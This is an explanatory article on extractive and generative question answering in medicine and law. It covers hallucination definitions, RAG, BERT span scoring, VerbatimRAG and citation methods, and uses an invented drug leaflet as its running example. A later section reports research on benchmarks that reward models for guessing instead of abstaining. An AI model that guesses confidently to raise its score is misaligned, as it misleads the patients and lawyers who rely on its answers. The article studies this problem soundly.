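# Extractive and Generative Question Answering: Unsupported Content and Reliability in Medicine and Law

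## Two ways of answering from documents, and what counts as unsupported

Question answering is the field of computing that builds systems to answer questions asked in ordinary language. Many of these systems work from a fixed body of text, such as medical journals, drug leaflets or court opinions, and they can answer in two ways. An extractive answer consists only of passages copied word for word from the source documents, such as the snippet under a search engine's link. A language model writes a generated answer in its own wording, with or without access to the documents. Language models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word.

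A system that only copies text cannot invent wording, but it can copy the wrong passage or one that misleads out of context, and it leaves the reader to put the pieces together. A language model can shorten, combine and simplify text, and it can also write things that no source contains. People usually call such output hallucination, a word that researchers define in incompatible ways. "Unsupported content" is a narrower and safer term for a statement in an answer that the given or cited sources do not back, whether or not it is true.

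### One question, five answers

Copying and free writing are the two ends of a scale, and there is room between them. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, mark five points on it, which they went on to compare in a study with human raters. An example shows the points more quickly than the definitions do. The drug and the leaflet here are invented. Someone asks, "My father has severe kidney disease. How many velmorin tablets can he take in a day?", and the only source is this passage:

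> Each tablet contains 200 mg of velmorin. Adults may take one tablet up to three times a day. Adults with severe kidney disease must not take more than 200 mg a day. Patients on dialysis must not take velmorin.

| Point on the scale | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Extractive | Adults with severe kidney disease must not take more than 200 mg a day. |
| Quoted | The daily limit: "Adults with severe kidney disease must not take more than 200 mg a day." As for the tablets: "Each tablet contains 200 mg of velmorin." |
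| Paraphrased | An adult whose kidney disease is severe may have at most 200 mg of velmorin daily, and there are 200 mg in every tablet. |
| Entailed | No more than one tablet a day. |
| Abstractive | No more than one tablet a day, with food to protect the stomach. |

Suppose a link to the leaflet followed everything in the table except the clause about food. The formal definitions compare each unit u of the answer, usually a sentence, with Q, the set of source quotes that the answer cites for u.

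At the extractive point, Q holds a single quote and the sentence u is that quote. At the quoted point, u contains its quotes word for word, in quotation marks and true to their original context, with as few other words as fluency allows. The sentence must also carry the same information as the quotes, so that if either is true, the other is too. Worledge and colleagues write this condition as Q ⇔ u. A paraphrase must meet the same condition without the quotation marks, and it can't add information, leave any out or skip a step of reasoning.

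The entailed point requires entailment in only one direction, Q ⇒ u, which means that u must be true if Q is. A limit of 200 mg and a tablet size of 200 mg together entail "no more than one tablet", but that phrase doesn't entail either figure. An entailed sentence can therefore omit details and draw conclusions, as long as it conveys no more than its quotes do. At the abstractive point, the condition applies only to claims that carry a citation and leaves the rest of the sentence unrestricted, which is how the detail about food got into the answer. Answers with no citations also belong here, and ordinary chatbot output is the usual example.

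Worledge and colleagues borrow a quick test from earlier work, in which a sentence counts as supported if one can truthfully put "According to the source" in front of it. "According to the leaflet, no more than one tablet a day" passes, but "According to the leaflet, take it with food" fails because the leaflet doesn't say this, even if the advice is sensible.

(Many papers use "abstractive" for any generated answer, faithful paraphrases included. On this scale the word covers only the end where uncited claims may come in.)

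The first four answers in the table contain no unsupported content, and a model could have written three of them, so generated wording is not a fault in itself. The way to check for unsupported content changes along the scale. A program can confirm that a quotation matches its source by comparing the two strings of characters. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires a judgement about meaning, which a person or another model has to make and can get wrong.

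### How the documents reach the model

Most systems that write answers from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They find documents relevant to a question and give them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version in three steps.

1. Before any question arrives, someone chooses the documents. Software cuts them into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
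2. When a question comes in, the system compares it with the stored passages, typically by the angle between the vectors (cosine similarity), and adds the closest few to the model's input.
3. The model writes its answer from the question and those passages together.

An extractive system can share the first two steps and then stop, showing the reader the passages themselves.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare the third step to an open-book exam. Asked for the year of a court decision, a model without documents has to rely on what it learned in training, and for an obscure case it may produce a plausible year that is wrong. With the court record in its input, it can find the year there. But Magesh and colleagues point out that where a special rule departs from a general one, the model may have seen far more text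 about the general rule in training, and may follow that rule instead of the passage it was given.

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that the standard RAG design has no built-in way to link a generated sentence to the passage it is based on, so developers have to add one.

### Faithful and true

Faithfulness is agreement between an answer and its sources. It is easy to mistake for truth, and the two come apart in both directions.

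Suppose a misprint in the velmorin leaflet gives the kidney limit as 2,000 mg. The answer "No more than ten tablets a day" would then be faithful to the source and properly cited, but the limit would be ten times too high. An extractive system would do no better, since it would copy the misprint.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition named bixonimania and published two blog posts and two mock research papers about it in early 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as a relatively rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. The episode is somewhat unclear as evidence about faithfulness, because the chatbots may have absorbed the papers in training or found them by searching, and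 because at least one paper stated plainly that it was made up, which a faithful answer would have mentioned. It does show that relying on a source gives little protection against error when the source is bad.

In law, a source can be accurate but out of date. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer in which the research tool Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different, real case that no court had overturned, in which the judges had described *Casey*. A reader who clicked the link would have found the test there.

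The opposite case is a true statement that the source does not contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had models summarise news articles in one sentence. One article covered the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model correctly added "2016", which can only have come from its training. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and are willing to accept such additions where they improve the summary. But the same sentence misnamed the politician Zac Goldsmith as "Zac Goldwin", and across the study more than 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. Those models are now very old, so the percentage is weak evidence about current systems, but a reader who has only the source still cannot tell a correct addition from a false one.

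Definitions of hallucination differ on these cases. Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document, though they allow paraphrase and inference. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compare output with the model's input and training data, so a falsehood faithfully learned in training is a factual error, not a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is false or cites a source that does not support it. The ten-tablet answer is therefore a hallucination under their definition but not under that of Maynez and colleagues. The reverse is true of a correct answer with no citation, which Magesh and colleagues class as incomplete. Two studies could report quite different hallucination rates for the same answers without either making a mistake.

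A claim can also be unsupported without contradicting the source. Nothing in the leaflet, for example, contradicts taking velmorin with food. Some scoring software checks only for contradictions, so it can give unsupported answers high scores. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written with no source text scored 0.978 out of 1 for faithfulness on this kind of check, higher than any of the answers written from retrieved passages.

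Researchers disagree about how faithful a system should be to the retrieved text. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats faithfulness and factual accuracy as a trade-off and proposes a method in which the model weighs the user's request, the retrieved text and its own stored knowledge without automatically deferring to any of them. This method might have caught the misprint, but a reader who checks the answer against the leaflet may find a mismatch and be unable to tell which is right.

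### Four kinds of error

Wrong or poor answers can arise at several stages, and copying protects against only one kind of error. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts judge each stage separately for 200 medical questions, and their scheme applies to the velmorin example with little change.

A retrieval error happens when the search returns the wrong material, such as the leaflet for a children's syrup. In a selection error, the system has the right leaflet but uses the wrong part of it. For example, it might copy "Adults may take one tablet up to three times a day" exactly, even though that is three times the father's limit. A wording error happens when the model restates the right sentence badly, for instance by dropping "severe" or changing "must not" to "should not normally". An omission happens when the answer leaves out something the reader needed.

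All five answers in the table make that last error. If the father is on dialysis, the correct number of tablets is zero. "No more than one tablet a day" still follows from the leaflet, because zero is no more than one, so the answer fully meets the entailment condition but omits the most important line. Faithfulness tests check only what an answer contains, so they don't detect this omission. Kim and colleagues had to measure completeness separately, by listing the statements a good answer must include and checking for each one.

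Errors of wording occur only in generated answers, but the other three can also affect a system that copies every word. The first of those three can be large. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the search component returned 16 passages per question, and the experts judged about 22% of them relevant. Together, the passages covered a third of the essential statements, so even a completely faithful answer based only on them would have missed the other two thirds.

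### Three positions

Designers of these systems can respond to the problem in three broad ways. The first is to show only passages copied from the sources and leave all interpretation to the reader. The second is to let the model write freely but attach citations to its claims, and have a person or a verifier (a model that judges whether a source supports a statement) check them. The third is to let the model write the connecting text while software allows text inside quotation marks only if it matches a source exactly.

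Research has focused mainly on citations. Of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 75% aim to cite evidence, 62% to attribute text to sources in some broader sense, and 13% to quote (many do more than one). These percentages measure how much attention each approach has received, not how well it works. The survey also excluded systems that generate no text.

The choice between the two methods hardly matters for a question about film directors, since a wrong answer does little harm and the reader may well notice it. It matters more for a drug dose, because someone may act on the figure before anyone has compared it with a source. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that the errors of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, included a dangerously high drug dose and misread research.

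In court, the false statement is often a precedent, an earlier decision that a lawyer cites as authority. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts these mistakes by how they can be caught. A free database search can expose a case that does not exist. If the case is real but does not support the lawyer's point, the only check Hicks offers is to read it carefully, and Magesh and colleagues think such errors are potentially more dangerous than invented cases for that reason. It is debatable how common these errors are. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of court decisions involving AI-invented material, had logged 2,334 cases by November 2026, a count that can include only errors somebody caught. He told Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, that he does not think that is very many, all things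 considered.

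## The case for answering only in the source's own words

The argument for copying is that software that takes its whole answer word for word from a document has no opportunity to invent wording, and a reader can check the answer against the passage it came from. A group at KR Labs and the Technical University of Vienna (TU Wien) has built an open-source system on this idea, called VerbatimRAG. The developers' article *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* (2025) uses the slogan "Extract, Don't Generate". The project's website, KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, describes answers composed "entirely from these exact passages", with citations that lead back to the source.

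Their reasoning starts from how a language model writes. It draws each next word from a range of probable ones, so even with the right passage in front of it, it can drift into a phrasing that is slightly off. In the article's example, the search finds the sentence "We created 60k examples" and the model answers "Around 58,000 examples". A system that only copies can't make that slip. (The example has an odd twist. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, put the size of their own synthetic training set at 58,000, so if the question was about that set, the answer was unfaithful to the passage and also right.)

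The article adds that errors accumulate when a system calls a language model many times for one question, to plan, search, combine and check. If each of eight calls has a 10% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The 10% is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that the calls are independent and that no later call catches an earlier mistake.

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) argue that readers cannot trust a generated answer without fact-checking it, and that having to fact-check everything defeats the purpose of such a tool in medicine, law or finance. People also often skip the check, because they tend to prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. When the answer is a copied passage, software has already checked that the words come from the source, so the reader only has to decide whether they answer the question.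 The case for copying is strongest where a single wrong character does damage, and the developers give drug doses, legal citations and financial figures as examples.

### Choosing a span

Systems that answer by copying from a source are older than chatbots. In the late 2010s, a standard test for them was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains about 100,000 question-answer pairs from crowd workers. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage, and the system had to mark the span that answered it. *BERT* (2018) introduced a language model of the same name, built to analyse text rather than write it. Its method for SQuAD is now outdated but still shows clearly how a span reader works.

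The model takes in the question and passage together and turns each word i of the passage into a vector Tᵢ, which reflects the word's meaning in that context. Training for the task adds only two vectors, S for "start" and E for "end". The word's start score is the dot product S·Tᵢ, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and its end score is E·Tᵢ. A span from word i to word j scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ. The model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start.

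In training, a formula turns the scores into probabilities. For the start it is

P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ),

where the sum runs over all words in the passage, and the formula for the end has the same form. Training then adjusts the model to make the correct start and end more probable.

Take two sentences from the invented velmorin leaflet: "Adults may take one tablet up to three times a day. Adults with severe kidney disease must not take more than 200 mg a day." The question is how much an adult with severe kidney disease can take. Suppose that only five words get scores high enough to matter:

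| Word | Start score | End score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "one" | 2.5 | – |
| "day" (first sentence) | – | 4.5 |
| "200" | 4.0 | – |
| "mg" | – | 3.5 |
| "day" (second sentence) | – | 4.0 |

The highest start and end scores add up to 8.5, but that span would start at "200" and end in the previous sentence, so the reader discards it. The best remaining span is "200 mg a day", with 4.0 + 4.0 = 8.0, which is the correct answer. "200 mg" scores 7.5 and "one tablet up to three times a day" scores 7.0. If the start score for "one" had been 3.6 instead of 2.5, the reader would have copied the wrong span word for word and returned three times the permitted dose.

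The second version of SQuAD added questions that the passage does not answer. BERT treats "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at a special token at the front of its input. This span's score is S·C + E·C, where C is the token's output vector and S and E are the learned start and end vectors. BERT returns a span from the passage only if its score exceeds the no-answer score by more than a threshold τ. Suppose someone asks about the dose in pregnancy, which the leaflet does not mention. The best span is the ordinary adult dose, with a score of 5.0, and the no-answer score is 6.0. With τ at 0, the model abstains. With τ at −2, a span only has to score above 4.0, so the model returns the ordinary adult dose as the dose in pregnancy.

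*U-Net* (2018), which describes another reader from the same year, reports that raising the threshold improved results on unanswerable questions but worsened them on answerable ones.

Researchers usually score this kind of work by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the words picked by the system that belong to the reference answer. Recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that the system picked. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), an average that is low if either number is low. If the reference answer were "200 mg" and the system returned "200 mg a day", precision would be 0.5, recall 1 and F1 about 0.67, even though the extra words would not harm a patient.

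The best version of *BERT* reached an F1 of 93.2 out of 100 on the first SQuAD, above the human score of 91.2. It reached 83.1 on the second, below the human score of 89.5. Those models are far behind today's, but the gap suggests that knowing when to copy nothing was harder than finding an answer known to be there. *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) compared extractive and generative readers across nine language models. Extractive readers did better on short texts and in unfamiliar subject areas, while generative readers did better on long texts.

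### Labelling the evidence word by word

A span reader of this kind returns one continuous stretch of text, which is often too little. The son or daughter asking about velmorin needs the kidney limit, the tablet size and the warning about dialysis, which are in three different sentences. The current design therefore replaces the start and end scores with a model that labels each word of a retrieved passage as evidence for an answer or not.

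KR Labs' *Verbatim-RAG Extractor* describes a model of this type with 150 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas many language models have billions. It processes the question and the passage as one sequence and estimates the probability that each word of the passage is evidence. Software then keeps the words above a threshold and joins neighbouring ones into spans. In the version Recski and colleagues tested, the threshold was 0.2, and the software also dropped spans shorter than 10 characters and merged those no more than 20 characters apart. If no word is above the threshold, the system returns nothing from that passage, so it needs no separate score to decide when to abstain.

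VerbatimRAG can also use a large language model for this step, with instructions to return exact text. The small model outputs only positions in the passage, so it cannot produce a word that the passage lacks. A large language model told to copy still generates text one word at a time, so software has to compare the result with the source before anyone can call it a quotation. The developers list verification as one of the system's parts.

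### How well it picks

Recski and colleagues tested extraction on the ACL Anthology, an open library of more than 120,000 research papers on language processing. They used a language model to write search queries based on passages from the papers, ran the queries through VerbatimRAG's search and kept the top five passages for each. Members of the team then judged whether each passage was relevant and highlighted the spans in the relevant ones that best answered the query. Annotation is slow, and they covered only the first 20 of 906 queries, which gave 100 query-passage pairs. They judged 47 of the passages relevant and marked 78 reference spans in them. The correct output for the other 53 was no spans.

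The small model learned from about 21,000 pairs labelled by a language model, Qwen 3.6 35B. The table compares it with three of the language-model extractors: GLM-5, which was the best of them, Qwen and Mistral. The results shown for Qwen and Mistral use a prompt that asks for whole supporting paragraphs.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small labelling model | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
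| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

The small model outperformed even the model that had labelled its training data, because it was more selective. It returned nothing for 60 of the 100 passages, while Mistral returned nothing for 35. Since 53 passages contained no evidence, Mistral must have highlighted text in at least 18 irrelevant passages, and the small model must have missed at least 7 relevant ones entirely.

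At an F1 of 53.6, about two thirds of the words the small model highlighted were in the reference spans, but it missed more than half of the reference words. It captured at least half of the text in 33 of the 78 reference spans, compared with 42 for GLM-5 and 59 for Mistral. The small model's highlighting may be good enough for a search tool whose user goes on to open the paper, but it misses a lot for anyone who takes the highlighted text as the full answer.

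But the labels are so subjective that it is hard to tell how poor the score is. One query asked about "parsing merge predicate sequence equivalence conditions". The paper it was based on was not among the top five results, and the annotators had to read about several other parsing algorithms before they could judge the passages. They highlighted a single sentence in one relevant passage, 92 of about 4,700 characters, and three quarters of the text in the other. Recski and colleagues acknowledge that an expert in parsing might have decided differently, and they did not measure how much their annotators agreed. A score of 53.6 would be excellent if two experts scored against each other reached only 60, but not if they reached 90.

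The lead over the language models is also fragile. The comparison used only twenty queries and included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The threshold of 0.2 was the best of four settings on these same 100 pairs, and at 0.5 the small model's F1 falls to 49.3, barely above that of GLM-5, which ran with a single prompt. It seems safer to conclude that a model small enough to run on an ordinary processor, at about half a second per passage, can roughly keep up with much larger ones at this task. That would be useful to a hospital that doesn't want to send patient records to an outside company.

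Results on other material fall in a similar range. KR Labs trained a general version of the model on texts that include medical papers and legal contracts, and its F1 ranged from 46 to 62 on four test sets. Kovács and colleagues had earlier entered VerbatimRAG's forerunner in a contest on answering questions from patients' hospital notes. That system used a language model to pick whole sentences. It had a precision of 48.1% and a recall of 56.8% against the sentences that annotators considered essential, so it missed more than four in ten of them. The organisers' system, built on a 70-billion-parameter model, had a higher precision of 71.6% but found only 21.9% of the essential sentences.

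### Whole answers compared

Picking the right words is only part of answering a question. In the TU Wien thesis *Evaluating Extraction-Based RAG*, Kunerth (2026) compared complete VerbatimRAG answers with generated ones. Recski works at the same university, so the test was not entirely independent. The questions came from CLAPnq, which contains nearly 5,000 questions with long reference answers and, as Recski and colleagues note, marks the source sentences supporting each answer. Kunerth scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

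When Kunerth supplied the right passages, VerbatimRAG scored 57.2 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, matching the strongest system trained specifically for the task, although it had no such training. The measure probably helped VerbatimRAG, because it rewards wording shared with the reference answers, which draw on particular sentences in the passages. A system that copies those sentences will tend to score well whether or not its answer reads well.

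When the systems had to find the passages themselves, all of them did worse, and VerbatimRAG scored slightly below the best generative system. Kunerth attributes this to VerbatimRAG's inability to make up for a failed search. A language model that receives the wrong passage may still answer correctly from what it learned in training, but a system that copies can only quote the passage it receives. It isn't obvious that this should count against copying. The language model's answer may well be true, but the retrieved text does not support it, and copying is meant to exclude unsupported statements.

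In a qualitative comparison, Kunerth also found VerbatimRAG's answers more faithful and concise than those of a strong generative system, but less complete and cohesive. Both extractors Kunerth tested often returned full sentences when a shorter span would have been enough.

### How far "hallucination-free" holds

The developers call their system hallucination-free in the titles of both the article and the 2026 paper. The claim is sound for the copied passages, provided software has checked them against the source. These passages cannot contain a made-up dose or quotation, and they cannot come from a nonexistent court case unless someone has put a fake one into the collection.

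Passages copied word for word can still mislead if the text around them is wrong. VerbatimRAG inserts its spans into a template, and by default a language model writes that template for each question. Kovács and colleagues print a sample answer about a man whose aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, had ruptured. The model wrote the heading "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:", and three sentences copied from the man's notes appear below it. The first mentions the rupture, and the third describes his surgical wound as healing well. The answer therefore lists the healing of the wound as a reason for the operation, even though all three sentences are copied accurately.

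Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates may introduce errors "at the framing level" and want future versions to check for them. They also report that they often had to use a language model to condense the copied sentences to meet the contest's 75-word limit, so not every final answer was verbatim.

VerbatimRAG has two other settings in which the language model does not write the template. *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* describes one that uses the same fixed text for every question, such as "Based on our research documents", and another in which software picks the prewritten template that best matches the question. With the fixed text, the claim about wording holds for the whole answer. A prewritten heading such as "Key Findings" can still appear above a sentence that reports no finding.

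Whether the label fits also depends on the definition of hallucination. An extractive answer under a neutral heading automatically passes Maynez and colleagues' test. Under Magesh and colleagues' standard, the overruled abortion test from Lexis+ AI would be a hallucination even if the tool had copied it word for word, because it is no longer the law.

The text being copied may be incomplete. When Recski and colleagues converted the ACL papers from PDF, the software replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders, so no answer could show them.

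Extractive systems can still select the wrong text. One query in the ACL test asked how many training examples remained after downsampling (deliberately discarding part of the data) in work on detecting hate speech. The search returned a passage full of statistics about a hate-speech dataset, but the passage did not mention downsampling. The small model and several others correctly returned nothing, while four extractors highlighted text anyway. A user of one of those four would have seen text that answered a different question, and the link to the source would have confirmed that it was copied accurately. A relevant sentence can also mislead if the extractor omits a condition stated nearby.

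Some questions also have answers that no source states directly. The developers recommend ordinary RAG for questions that require combining passages in a way no single source does, or that call for interpretation, such as "What are the main themes?" Even with the velmorin question, a reader given a copied answer must still divide the daily limit by the tablet size. As a compromise, the article suggests sending factual questions to VerbatimRAG and analytical ones to a system that writes its own answers. This would require a way to sort the questions, and "How many velmorin tablets can he take in a day?" looks like a request for a single fact even though answering it takes a calculation.

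## The case for generated answers with citations and checks

A worried son or daughter given only sentences copied from the velmorin leaflet may still get the dose wrong when calculating the number of tablets. Supporters of generated answers think a language model will often do this calculation better.

Many ordinary questions require the same kind of work. Comparing two drugs may require two leaflets, neither of which mentions the other drug. A leaflet for doctors might rule out velmorin for patients with an eGFR (a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood) below 15, and copying that line won't help someone who has never heard of eGFR. This is consistent with Kunerth's finding that copied answers were less complete than generated ones.

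Supporters accept that a model will sometimes make claims its sources do not back, and they rely on citations and verifiers to catch these claims. The strength of their case depends on how many errors the checks catch and how many sound answers they make worse.

### Writing one word at a time

The span reader in *BERT* scores positions in a passage. A generative reader scores words, and it can pick any word in its vocabulary. In the readers that Luo and colleagues tested, one part of the model turns the question and passage into a set of vectors, h, and another part writes the answer a₁, a₂, …, a_K. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words:

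P(a₁ … a_K) = P(a₁ | h) × P(a₂ | h, a₁) × … × P(a_K | h, a₁ … a_K₋₁).

Each word in a generated answer depends on the question, the passage and every word already written. Chatbots work much the same way, continuing a text that begins with the question and the retrieved passages.

Suppose a model has written "He can take no more than" and gives the next word these invented probabilities: 0.90 for "one", 0.06 for "three" and 0.04 for everything else. A system that always takes the most probable word writes "one", while a system that draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities writes "three" about once in 17 answers and then continues with words that fit "three". Neither system compares the finished sentence with the leaflet. The freedom to choose words that aren't in the leaflet also lets the model write "no more than one tablet a day", which is correct even though the leaflet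 doesn't contain that phrase.

### An early comparison of copying and writing

Luo and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of the two methods in 2022. They used MRQA, a collection of 12 question-answering datasets, training their readers on six and testing them on those six and the six unfamiliar ones. They built extractive and generative readers on the same two language models, T5 and BART, to reduce the chance that one method would score higher just because it used a better model. They also tested extractive readers based on two other models. The table gives average F1 scores for four of the readers after training on all six datasets.

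| Reader | Six familiar datasets | Six unfamiliar datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5, extractive | 81.6 | 66.8 |
| T5, generative | 81.2 | 63.7 |
| BART, extractive | 79.1 | 64.1 |
| BART, generative | 78.6 | 60.5 |

In the table, extractive readers look slightly better than generative ones on familiar datasets and clearly better on unfamiliar ones, but the extractive T5 reader has 335 million parameters and the generative one 223 million. When Luo and colleagues gave both methods a T5 of the same size, the generative reader scored higher, by 81.2 to 79.9 on familiar datasets and by 63.7 to 62.6 on unfamiliar ones. With BART, the extractive reader scored higher with half as many parameters as the generative one.

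On the familiar datasets, extractive readers did better when the question and passage together had fewer than 600 words, and generative readers did better on longer inputs. On SearchQA, whose passages average over 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), the T5 readers scored 86.5 when generating answers and 82.9 when extracting them.

The generative readers also made mistakes that copying prevents. T5's vocabulary lacked 94 of the 119 rare characters in the answers, so its generative reader changed the surname Skłodowska to "Skodowska" and the Katyń Museum to the "Katy Museum". On answers with rare characters in the unfamiliar datasets, it scored 59.3, against 85.2 for the extractive T5 reader.

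These models are tiny by current standards, so their exact scores matter little now. A more lasting limitation is that every reference answer in MRQA is a span of the passage. The generative readers could write at most 16 tokens and had no opportunity to combine or explain anything. On questions chosen to suit copying, they nearly matched the extractive readers, but the experiment could not show whether they were better at questions that copying cannot answer.

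### When training and the passage disagree

A missing letter can make a model depart from its source, but a more serious cause is its training, which affects every word it writes. If its training data had given velmorin's ordinary dose a thousand times and the retrieved passage gave the kidney limit once, both would influence the probability of "three".

*ReDeEP* (2024) detects hallucination in RAG by examining the model's "copying heads", which carry information from the retrieved text towards the output, and its feed-forward layers, which add knowledge from training. When the model had learned the truthful answer, the copying heads used the retrieved text more accurately and the feed-forward layers added less knowledge than when it hallucinated. To reduce hallucination, *ReDeEP* proposes strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers.

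How often a model answers from its training rather than from the text it is given depends heavily on the set-up. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five recent models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put a false sentence before each one. For example, a question about who directed an obscure film came after a sentence naming the wrong director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

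In that second condition, models accepted the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it for 84.6% of obscure subjects and 53.8% of well-known ones. The instructions also made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the sentence 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement between earlier experiments to the quality of their documents. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed one about 96% of the time. The 2021 passages were existing texts with one name swapped, so the rest still fitted the original name, whereas the 2024 passages were fluent and consistent throughout.

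This is fairly good news for RAG, since a current model given one clear passage nearly always follows it. Here the model's answers were faithful but wrong, because every sentence it was given was false. But a single sentence about a film director is an easy test. It doesn't cover the case that worries Magesh and colleagues, where a passage states an exception and the model has learned the general rule. A chat in which the model has already given a dose from memory before someone uploads the leaflet also looks more like the 85% condition than the 99% one.

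### Scores that reward guessing

When the passage does not contain the answer, the model should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have in effect trained models to guess instead. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose Model A abstains when it is unsure, and Model B is the same except that it always guesses. Model B will score higher, so developers who select for scores will end up with models like B.

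Part of their argument is about an earlier stage, before developers try to correct a model's errors. They take a model fresh from next-word training and use it to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones, by whether the probability it gives a statement exceeds a threshold. They then prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's generated statements that are erroneous, and err_iiv is its error rate at the sorting task, on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training data. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The model also can't work out a birthday missing from the training data from any pattern, so err_iiv is high and the model must produce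 errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A retrieved passage that contains the birthday removes much of that problem. But if the search returns the wrong passage, retrieval doesn't help, and the model has an incentive to guess. Suppose the question is again about velmorin in pregnancy, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above L / (1 + L). With L at 1, the pregnancy guess earns −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better. With L at 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

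In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found that only one of ten influential benchmarks gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They also had four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. Gemini's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution. The other three models also lost accuracy. When the question stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers that the researchers tried.

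The questions in that experiment came without documents, so the numbers do not apply to RAG, although Kalai and colleagues say their analysis covers systems that search and retrieve. Their practical conclusion, that better scoring can reduce guessing, favours generated answers. *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary from OpenAI, where most of the team worked, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Extractive systems also need to be able to abstain, as *BERT*'s threshold for "no answer" showed.

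### Citing after writing, or choosing evidence first

Citations are meant to show readers where an answer departs from its source, and systems add them at different stages. In *VeriCite* (2025), the model drafts an answer from the question and all the retrieved passages, with citations in each statement, and the system then verifies and refines the draft. Other systems generate an answer without citations, then look for sources.

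If a system finds a source after the model has written a sentence, the model may not have used that source to write it. For example, a model may remember from training that people should take some painkillers with food and write the same about velmorin, leaving the system to search for a passage that seems to support the claim. If the passage does support it, a reader can use it to check the claim, whether or not the model used it. But the system may instead cite a passage that is only similar to the claim and doesn't support it.

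*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reverses the order. The system selects the relevant parts of the sources and then writes from them, so the sources to cite are already identified. For the velmorin question, it might choose the kidney limit and the tablet size for one sentence and the dialysis warning for another. Its citations point to much shorter passages than those of earlier methods and cut people's fact-checking time by almost 50%, with little effect on citation accuracy. The answers matched or beat those of existing methods.

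*FAIR-RAG* (2025) adds a step before writing, in which the system judges whether it has gathered enough evidence. It then passes the evidence to a language model with instructions to use nothing else, cite every claim and state plainly if the evidence falls short. Despite these instructions, the model can still write any word in its vocabulary, and it can misread the evidence even when the system has chosen the right evidence.

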